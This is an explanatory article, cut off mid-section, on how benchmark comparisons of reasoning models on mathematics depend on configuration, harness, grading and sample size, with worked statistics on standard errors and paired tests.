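# Comparing frontier reasoning models on mathematics: what differences in skill profile can and cannot establish

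## What is being compared when two models take the same mathematics test?

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule. AI laboratories and independent evaluators give the same benchmark to two or more language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) and publish the share of problems each one solves. Most of the strongest models are now reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Some evaluators also sort the problems by the ability they require and report separate scores for abilities such as computation and constructing proofs. Readers use these scores to choose a model, to judge whether a new version improves on an old one, and to argue about what caused the improvement. Each use depends on a different claim, and the same pair of scores can support one claim without settling the others.

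### Reasoning models and their versions

OpenAI announced o1, the model that made this approach widely known, in September 2024. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes how o1's successors work. The model first generates "reasoning tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), in which it breaks the problem into parts and considers several approaches, and then it produces the answer. The reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. OpenAI charges users for these tokens but doesn't show them.

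Mathematics suits the training of reasoning models because a program can check the final answer. When DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and coding problems, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The training did not teach R1 to follow human-selected worked examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Because the reward depends only on the answer, two models trained this way may reach the same answer by quite different methods.

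A "version" of a model can be a newly trained generation, an early or more finished release, or a smaller, cheaper relative such as o4-mini. The early release o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems on a 2024 school competition, while the more finished o1 solved 74.4%. A suffix can also mark a setting, as in o4-mini-high, which is o4-mini set to produce more working. Even a full name can be ambiguous. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one offered to developers.

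### Why a score belongs to a configuration

"High" refers to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much working a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's models accept some or all of six levels, from "none" to "xhigh", and the default differs between models. An evaluator who leaves two models on their defaults may therefore run them at different levels. The available levels also differ between companies. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of models that work with company data, Kimi K3 ran at high effort when medium was requested, because it has no medium level. Token limits can also affect scores, because a model that reaches its limit in the middle of its working may return no answer, and most scoring rules count a missing answer as wrong.

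A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that prompts it, runs its tools, and may combine or check several attempts. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) shows how much combining attempts can affect a score. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% when software took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best. A rival that scored 80% would rank above o1 by the first figure and below it by the other two.

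Giving both models identical settings does not remove the problem. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena, their evaluation platform, at first allowed every model 20 uses of its code-running tool per problem on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. When they raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Proprietary models gained less because they had kept more closely to the instruction to limit their tool use. The lower limit had therefore widened the gap between proprietary models and others such as DeepSeek-v3.2.

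A test measures a configuration, which is a model together with its reasoning effort, token limit, tools and harness. Some evaluators now label their results by configuration. The research organisation Epoch AI lists entries such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude Opus 4.6 (max)", and *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark outside mathematics, tested 18 model variants in 42 configurations. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra instead gives the highest score at any effort on each benchmark, so a single column can mix several configurations of one model.

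### Scores, skill labels and skill profiles

A final-answer test checks only the answer, usually by program. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, the model submits a short piece of code that returns the answer and receives one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). In a proof-graded test, people, a model or a proof checker judge the whole argument. Final-answer tests take little labour to grade and are easy to enlarge, but a model can earn the point with a good guess. Proof grading prevents this but takes a lot of labour, which keeps the tests small. For example, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems, which Dekoninck and colleagues graded with a jury of three models followed by a human review of every solution. Formal proofs are written in the programming language Lean so that software can verify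 each step. They need no human judge, but they also require the model to write Lean.

The usual score is pass@1, the average share of problems solved in a single attempt. If a model makes *m* attempts at each of *n* problems and solves problem *i* on *c*ᵢ of them, its estimated pass@1 is

(1/*n*) × (*c*₁/*m* + *c*₂/*m* + … + *c*ₙ/*m*).

A related score, pass@k, is the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. Two models can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. If one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem on half of its attempts, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four independent attempts, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. o1's 83% is a majority-vote score, a third measure that gives credit only when the most common answer is correct.

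A skill label marks a problem as requiring a certain ability, and a skill profile is a model's set of scores, one for each label. Labels are less reliable than they look, because a problem seldom forces a solver to use one particular ability. For example, a solver can find the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ in at least two ways. Someone who knows modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) will notice that 7² = 49 leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by 10. Since 7²⁰²⁶ = 49¹⁰¹³ and 1,013 is odd, 7²⁰²⁶ also leaves the same remainder as −1, so its last digit is 9. Someone without that technique can write out the last digits of the first few powers, 7, 9, 3, 1, 7, 9, and see that they repeat every four. Because 2026 is two more than a multiple of four, the answer is the second digit in the cycle, again 9. The problem could be labelled "modular arithmetic" or "finding patterns from examples",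 and a grader who sees only a correct final answer cannot tell which ability the solver used.

*GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts problems under twelve skills and uses them to compare GPT-5-thinking with o4-mini-high. It files a puzzle about fish that eat one another under writing and presentation, with a note that the solution uses induction, which the same scheme lists under problem-solving strategies.

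### From school exercises to open problems

The early standard benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, draw mainly on elementary and high-school mathematics. By September 2024 OpenAI considered both useless for telling the best models apart and reported AIME scores instead. Its older model GPT-4o, which does not write out long working, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, against o1's 74%. Less than two years later, GPT-5.5 reached 97% on the 2026 AIME, and Dekoninck and colleagues retired the exam from their active suite. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Proof contests became saturated even faster. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 edition.

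FrontierMath, whose problems were written by expert mathematicians, was meant to stay difficult for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the top tier in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% later that year.

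Evaluators have responded by taking problems from current research. MathArena builds a new set of final-answer questions each month from recently published papers and drops each set after three months. This limits contamination, which is the presence of test problems or close copies in a model's training data. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from unsolved problems. FrontierMath Erdős, which it announced in September 2026 and lists in *AI in math*, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026.

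GPT-6.1 Sol was the strongest model on MathArena's research problems in autumn 2026. It solved 90.4% of the October final-answer questions, and its estimated average across the active tests was 80.6%. GPT-5, the top model a year earlier, had an estimated average of a little under 20%, and o4-mini had one of 17.6%. Formal proof was harder for every model, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 47.2%.

Models are improving so quickly that two released within a year of each other can score near opposite ends of the same benchmark, as Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra do on FrontierMath's top tier. Breaking down their results by skill then shows little, because one model fails nearly all the problems and the other solves most of them.

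### Five claims that a comparison may support

Suppose a laboratory releases two hypothetical models, Heron 1 and, some months later, Heron 2. An evaluator gives each model the same 60 final-answer problems, with one attempt per problem and identical settings. Fifteen of the problems are labeled "modular arithmetic".

| Problems | Number | Solved by Heron 1 | Solved by Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
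| Modular arithmetic | 15 | 6 | 11 |
| All others | 45 | 30 | 31 |
| Whole test | 60 | 36 (60%) | 42 (70%) |

The laboratory mentions that it added many number-theory problems to Heron 2's training. A reader could draw any of these conclusions:

1. The two models' scores differ on this test.
2. The gap would recur on fresh problems of the same kind.
3. The gap lies in a named skill, modular arithmetic.
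4. Heron 2 is better at mathematics generally.
5. The extra number-theory training caused the gap.

The counts don't establish the first of these, that the models' pass@1 differs on these problems, because they come from a single attempt per problem. Models generate text partly by chance, so on another run Heron 1 might solve 39 of the 60 and Heron 2 might solve 40. To establish the difference, the evaluator has to run both models several times and check that the answer key is right, but doesn't need new problems.

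Rerunning the same 60 problems cannot show that the gap would recur on other problems. If five of them were in Heron 2's training data, Heron 2 may win those five on every rerun. Estimating the gap on new problems requires testing on new problems, or at least a calculation that treats the 60 as a sample from a larger pool. A lead on one of MathArena's monthly sets can reverse on the next. In August 2026, Opus 5.5 led Google's Gemini 4 Argon on final-answer questions by 86.0% to 82.5%, a difference of two of the 57 questions, but Argon led by 5.6 points in September and by 3.2 in October. GPT-6.1 Sol finished ahead of both in all three months, so its lead is better supported than Opus 5.5's August lead over Argon.

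In the table, five of Heron 2's six extra problems are labelled modular arithmetic, but this may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than a gain in that skill. Suppose that both models always solve 30 of the other 45 problems and that neither can solve another 14. Heron 2 could then gain only one problem outside modular arithmetic, so any improvement, even in careful checking or persistence, would have appeared mostly under that label. New problems with the same mix of difficulties would reproduce the pattern without showing which skill improved. Supporting a claim about a skill requires problems of similar difficulty with and without the label, and some reason to think that the models solve the labelled problems by the labelled method.

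Showing that one model is better at mathematics overall requires testing a broad range of skills. Heron 2's 60 problems require only final answers, and a lead there may not carry over to proofs. In Dekoninck and colleagues' results, GPT-6.1 Sol comes first on every active benchmark except the one that requires formal proofs, where it scores 35.8% against 47.2% for Opus 5.5. They suggest that better coding may explain Opus 5.5's lead. Whether Sol is better at mathematics overall depends partly on how much weight formal proof deserves, which further testing cannot determine.

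The added number-theory problems may not explain the difference between the two Herons, because the laboratory may have changed many other things as well. Real releases usually combine changes. OpenAI, for example, attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training (the initial stage of learning from text), reinforcement learning and alignment. The cleanest evidence would come from training two copies of a model, only one of them with the added number-theory problems, and testing both. Outsiders can rarely run that experiment on a commercial model.

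Some of the five claims can be true even if earlier ones are false. If Heron 2 had solved five more problems in modular arithmetic and five fewer in geometry, the totals would be equal, but the difference in skill might still be real. Similarly, the added training could have helped Heron 2 even if some other change had done more harm and its total had fallen.

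## How is a head-to-head test run, and which settings change the score?

All five claims depend on scores, and the evaluator's choice of instructions, tools, limits, number of attempts and scoring rule can favour one model.

### One FrontierMath problem, from prompt to score

A FrontierMath run normally gives the model one attempt at each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt, which tells the model that it may think out loud, run Python code, and submit an answer when it is confident. The prompt also advises the model to plan first and to check its answer before submitting it. It ends with the problem and the type of answer required, often an integer.

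The Python tool runs each piece of code for at most 30 seconds and saves nothing between calls, so the model has to define its variables again each time. A model can test a conjecture on small cases or carry out a long calculation, but it can't leave a search running for hours.

The model submits its answer as code, so it doesn't have to work out every digit. If the answer is 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, for example, it can submit a function that returns that expression instead of writing out all 31 digits. Software runs the function, again for at most 30 seconds, and compares the result with the correct answer.

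Everything the model reads and writes counts towards a token limit. At 660,000 tokens the harness forces the model to submit an answer in its next message, so that a model still working can give its best guess. At 1,000,000 tokens the harness ends the conversation.

An attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests to Google's servers kept failing on 21 of the 290 problems. Staff retried each one at least ten times and then marked it wrong, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The model scored 10%, but it could have scored as much as 17% if it had solved those 21 problems. Epoch AI had similar trouble with GPT-5.2 Pro and entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The resulting record of 31% came from a different harness than Epoch AI usually uses.

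### How MathArena runs contests and grades proofs

MathArena began with recent contests to limit contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues give each model the settings that its provider recommends and as many tokens as the provider allows. They usually average several attempts per problem. If a request fails, they retry it until it succeeds. Before releasing their own scores, they also try to reproduce the provider's published ones, and this check has exposed several faults in their setup.

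For contests with short answers, MathArena instructs models to put their final answer in a box. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did this, however detailed the instructions were. MathArena now asks any model that gets the format wrong to restate its answer, so that a formatting error doesn't count as a mathematical one. Until August 2026, a program checked whether the boxed answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. MathArena then replaced the program with a language model, which agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of earlier responses.

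In the same month, MathArena began running each model in its recommended coding harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The models can use Python and other mathematical software but not the internet, because the questions come from papers that also contain the answers.

Proofs take more work to grade. The official jury of the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, graded some models' solutions. The jury knew that the solutions came from AI, but not which model wrote them. For the 2026 USAMO, a language model drafted a grading scheme for each problem, and people heavily revised most of the schemes. Every proof was then rewritten in a standard format to reduce the influence of style, and a jury of three models graded it. If their grades were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, each model saw all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest new grade counted. Dekoninck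 and colleagues chose the lowest grade because model graders tend to be too generous.

### How reliable are model graders of proofs?

On the USAMO, the jury's scores came within a point of the scores people gave after reviewing every solution. Some of the individual graders did much worse.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader |
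|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

All three graders ranked the models in the right order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades narrowed the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 from 48 points to 29. The jury's close agreement with the human reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations and, on the two geometry problems, mostly considered only faults that at least one grader had found. If all three graders missed a fault in those problems, the reviewers probably would have missed it too.

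Models look less reliable as graders when they are checked against separate human grades. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave five models 200 Olympiad proofs that experts had already graded, together with a correct solution to each problem. The models' pass-or-fail decisions matched the experts' on 80% to 88% of the proofs. The experts had failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a grader that failed every proof would have matched them that often. Agreement also varied between runs. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap model with downloadable weights, reached 87.5% in its best run but averaged 85.1% over four.

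Grayzel also tested a majority vote of three cheap models on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The vote passed 91% of the proofs that the experts had passed, and 74% of the proofs it passed deserved to. Those figures imply that it also passed about 16% of the proofs that the experts had failed. If the experts would pass a share *p* of a model's proofs, the vote would therefore pass about

0.91*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.75*p*.

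Two models that are 20 points apart by the experts' grades would then be only 15 points apart by the vote, assuming the vote makes errors at the same rates for both. The same effect may explain the USAMO results. Opus 4.6 wrote more faulty proofs than any other model, so a lenient grader had the most opportunities to raise its score. If a grader is more lenient towards one model's style, the distortion could be larger and go in either direction.

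Requiring all three models to pass a proof made passes more reliable (86% were correct), but only 78% of the proofs that should have passed did. Raising the graders' reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B much better at grading but made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much does reasoning effort matter?

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort levels on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. They ran each problem ten times and kept the prompt the same. The table gives average scores for the four models they ran at all five levels. Luna, Terra and Sol are OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family, and Luna is the cheapest to run.

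| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

Luna's score rises by 71 points without any change to the model or the problems. Luna leads Terra by 18 points with reasoning turned off but trails it by 14 at low effort. At high and xhigh effort, the two are so close that chance could decide which comes first. Claude Sonnet 5 beats all three OpenAI models with reasoning turned off but comes last at low effort, where it scores lower than it does without reasoning.

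Changing the effort setting can also reverse a comparison between a model and its successor. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, one mathematics score requires correct answers on all four attempts. At xhigh effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and the older GPT-6 Astra 92.5%. At low effort, the older model scored 91.7% and the newer one only 57.2%. The low setting produced different amounts of reasoning in the two models, even though they come from the same company. Across the whole exam, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 reasoning tokens at low effort, while GPT-6 Astra used 65.

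The same results show how effort can change a skill profile. Mathematics was the weakest of GPT-6.2 Astra's four areas in the exam at low effort and the strongest at xhigh, while its score in the area labelled "reasoning" stayed at 88.9%. The weak mathematics result came mainly from limited effort, so the low-effort profile alone could mislead a reader into thinking the model was bad at mathematics.

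More effort can also help on problems without a single correct answer. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests models on constructing mathematical objects, such as large sets of points with a certain property, and scores each object's quality relative to a reference. On 25 of these problems, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.87 at medium effort, 1.01 at high and 1.06 at xhigh.

Setting two models to the same effort label does not make the comparison equal, because developers implement effort in different ways. Sun and colleagues explain that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort level named in the prompt, while the Qwen3 models stop reasoning when they reach a budget. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to follow its effort levels by penalizing it for exceeding a token budget.

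### How much do tools, limits and the harness matter?

Web search can change what a problem tests. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, but that it had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but if a rival without web search had failed the same problem, that would not have shown it was worse at mathematics.

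Token limits mostly affect hard problems, where models use the most tokens. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the AIME but did poorly on Apex Shortlist, a set of much harder contest problems. The low score understated the model's ability. It was often reaching its limit of 128,000 tokens, and its score improved considerably once they changed an outdated setting. Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token budget tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models had begun to exceed the old one.

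Even the wording of the prompt can change the score. Gemini 3 Flash did worse on MathArena than Google had reported, and it sometimes failed fairly easy problems while solving harder ones. This happened because the phrase "think step by step" in the prompt somehow made the model stop reasoning too soon. Its performance improved significantly when Dekoninck and colleagues removed the phrase.

The effect of the harness depends on the task. One of the largest measured effects is outside mathematics, on a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The first carries forward only the notes the model saves, and the second also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 98.6% with the second. At low effort, it scored 17.5% with the first and 98.0% with the second.

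On MathArena's final-answer questions, by contrast, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 40% and 43% in three coding harnesses, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 45% and 48% in four. These harnesses all give the model much the same abilities. A harness that makes the model criticise and revise its work can have a larger effect. Dekoninck and colleagues tried this on BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove false statements and gives them credit when they don't claim to have done so. With up to two rounds of criticism, Step 3.5 Flash rose from 7.1% to 27.8% and overtook GLM 5.1, which moved only from 12.1% to 12.5%.

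A model can also get the same score in two harnesses while solving different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in its web app and six in Epoch AI's usual harness, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two runs solved eight distinct problems in total, so they had only four in common. Chance may explain some of the difference.

### Why did o3-mini score both 11% and 32%?

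When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, at high effort and with a Python tool, but called the figure provisional. OpenAI's figure without tools was no more than 10%. Epoch AI then tested the public model at high effort and got 11%, even though its harness also allowed Python.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's run and could only suggest explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or allowed much more computation per problem. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

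The difference in problems explains at most part of the gap. Epoch AI's 11% corresponds to about 32 correct answers. Even if OpenAI's 180 problems were all among the 290 and included all 32 that the model solved, its score on those 180 would have been only 18%. Extra computation is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who had access to the model's working from the higher-scoring run, described it as extremely long and said the model often caught its own mistakes and tried another approach.

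Some readers suspected that familiarity with the problems had helped o3-mini. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50 of them. Later results give some reason to doubt that this access inflates scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 hardest-tier problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. However, those results are for a different model, so they don't settle whether familiarity helped o3-mini.

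Both figures may be accurate for their own configurations, but it would be a mistake to compare o3-mini's figure from one with a rival's figure from the other. For example, a rival that scored 20% in Epoch AI's harness would look much worse than o3-mini next to OpenAI's 32%, even though it solved nearly twice as many problems as o3-mini under the same conditions.

### What would a fair match hold equal?

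An evaluator could give both models the same number of tokens. This shows which model uses them better, but it favours models that reason briefly and ignores price per token, which may differ greatly between models. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests how well models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, two models stood out for what they achieved at a given cost. GPT-6 Astra is expensive per token but uses few tokens, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheap per token, so a comparison at equal tokens would remove DeepSeek's main advantage.

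Matching models by cost shows a buyer which one solves more problems for the same money. At xhigh, Luna and Terra have almost the same AIME score, but Sun and colleagues spent $29.20 on all their AIME runs with Terra and $4.90 on the same number with Luna. Luna is clearly the better choice for a buyer on these problems. That can change whenever a company changes its prices, even if the models stay the same.

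Equal cost can also be hard to enforce. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), evaluators gave each model $300 and 72 hours per unsolved problem. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the evaluators used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The evaluators excluded one solution that had cost $405. Astra was still the only model to solve any of the 68 problems, and it solved two.

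The third option is to run each model at its best setting, which shows the most each can do. *AutoformBench* comes close to this in its main comparison, with some models at high, one at xhigh and others at max. This option suits someone who wants to know whether any available model can solve a problem, whatever the cost, but it favors a company that sells a very expensive setting. An evaluator who tries five settings and reports the highest score will also tend to overstate the model's ability a little, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck.

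Scores are also hard to compare when models get different numbers of attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of FrontierMath's hardest tier in a single run, while GPT-5.4 at xhigh solved 38% at least once in ten runs. The second result is weaker because a user would need some way to recognise a correct answer among the ten.

An evaluator with enough budget can run both models at several effort levels and report the score, tokens and cost at each, rather than choosing one level in advance. If one model scores higher at every cost, a buyer can simply choose that model. If the models' score curves cross, as those of Luna and Terra do when plotted by effort level, the better model depends on how much reasoning the user is willing to pay for.

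## When is a gap between two scores larger than chance?

Chance affects a comparison because models' answers vary between attempts and because scores depend on which problems were chosen. Only the variation between attempts matters for a claim about one particular test, but both matter for a claim about new problems.

### How do attempts and problems each add to the error?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible problems. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of attempts on which a model would solve problem *i* in the long run. A single attempt scores 1 or 0, with variance *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ). If the model makes *K* attempts at each of *n* problems, the variance of its average score is

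(1/*n*) × [Var(*x*) + (average of *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ))/*K*].

The first term in the brackets comes from the choice of problems and the second from the attempts. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both. The square root of the variance is the standard error. On a large test, the measured score falls within about two standard errors of the true score 95% of the time.

In one of Miller's examples, the solve rates *x*ᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/(6*K*). On a test of 30 problems, the size of the AIME, this gives the following errors in percentage points. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total error, so the total is less than the sum of the parts.

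| Attempts per problem | Error from attempts | Error from choice of problems | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Published error figures often cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and coding, gives standard errors on the 2024 AIME of 1.8 points with 16 attempts per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. If these figures included the uncertainty from the choice of problems, they would not keep falling towards zero as attempts were added. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses 50 attempts per problem but bases its significance tests on the number of problems, because repeated attempts do not create new ones.

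Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. In a true-or-false version of the example above, a temperature of zero turns every solve rate above one half into 1 and every other rate into 0. The attempts no longer vary, but the variance from the choice of problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single attempt at the normal temperature, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

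### How far do scores move between runs?

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, ran several models 50 times each on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Single-run scores ranged from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 70% to 100% for o3-mini. Even two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points. The Llama model's single-run scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a 5-point difference between two of its five-run averages is not unusual, but a 10-point difference is rare.

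Fifty runs per model are enough to establish a gap that a comparison of single runs would often reverse. Over 50 runs on the same 30 problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 78.0% and o3-mini at high effort averaged 82.5%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus would score higher in about one in four single-run comparisons. But the 4.5-point gap between the averages is more than four times its standard error of about 1 point, so o3-mini was better on these problems. That standard error does not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

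Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. They used the 2024 AIME, 40 problems from another school contest and 500 problems from MATH. They report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. A standard deviation of 15 points is impossible on the AIME if attempts are independent, because the maximum for 30 problems is 9.1 points. The 15-point figure is probably the spread between low and high runs. A later table, based on ten runs per model, gives AIME standard deviations of up to 8.9 points.

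They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also found that one model's AIME average varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages, so the hardware probably accounts for only part of that variation.

### Why compare the models problem by problem?

Suppose that model A solves 27 of 30 problems and model B solves 24, with one attempt each. The gap is 10 points. If an evaluator knows only the totals, the standard error of the gap is

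√(0.9 × 0.1/30 + 0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +28 points, so the result is compatible with B being the better model.

An evaluator who has the individual results can make a paired comparison.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 23 | 4 |
| A fails | 1 | 2 |

The 25 problems on which the models agree favour neither. If the models were equally good, each of the other five would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance that at least four would favour A is 6/32. Including results just as lopsided in B's favour doubles this to 12/32, or 0.375. This is the *p*-value, the chance that equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided. Researchers usually call a gap significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

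On 30 problems with one attempt each, the smallest gap that can pass this test is six problems, or 20 percentage points, and it passes only if B solves no problem that A fails. Under the same condition, a gap of five problems gives *p* = 0.0625.

On MathArena's 53 formal-proof problems, Opus 5.5 solved 25 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19. The *p*-value for that gap depends on how many problems both models solved. If Opus solved every problem that Sol solved and six more, *p* = 0.03. If Sol solved just one problem that Opus failed, Opus would have solved seven that Sol failed, and *p* would rise to 0.07. Opus's lead could therefore be due to chance rather than the better coding that Dekoninck and colleagues suggest.

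When models make several attempts, the evaluator can subtract one model's solve rate from the other's on each problem. If *d*ᵢ is that difference and *d̄* its average, the standard error of the gap is

√[Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))].

Pairing usually makes the standard error of the difference smaller because models tend to fail the same problems, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends the paired version whenever both models' results on each problem are available.

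### How many problems would be enough?

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many problems it needs. For a true gap of *δ*, the number is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the models on a single problem. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

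Suppose the models' true scores are 80% and 85% and each makes one attempt per problem. In an unpaired comparison, *V* = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2875, and the test needs about 900 problems. If the evaluator instead pairs the results, and the models differ on 15% of the problems, with the better model alone solving 10% and the other alone solving 5%, then *V* = 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the formula gives about 460 problems. A slightly more exact formula for paired right-or-wrong results gives about 470.

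Pairing halves the number of problems needed, but 470 is still more than 15 times the length of the AIME. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The correlation it assumes implies 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions.

Making more attempts at each problem can partly make up for having few problems. In another of Miller's examples, with the same correction, going from one attempt per question to ten on a 198-question test reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. More attempts could not reduce it below about 6.

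A test that is too small also exaggerates the differences it detects. If two models are truly 5 points apart, a single-attempt comparison on 30 problems is significant only if the observed gap is at least 20 points. An evaluator who publishes only significant results would therefore report a gap at least four times the true one.

### Can careful repetition make a small test usable?

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to the usual way of calculating intervals on small tests. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For 27 correct answers out of 30, that interval runs from 79% to 101%, which includes impossible scores. For 30 out of 30, it has no width, as if the model could never fail.

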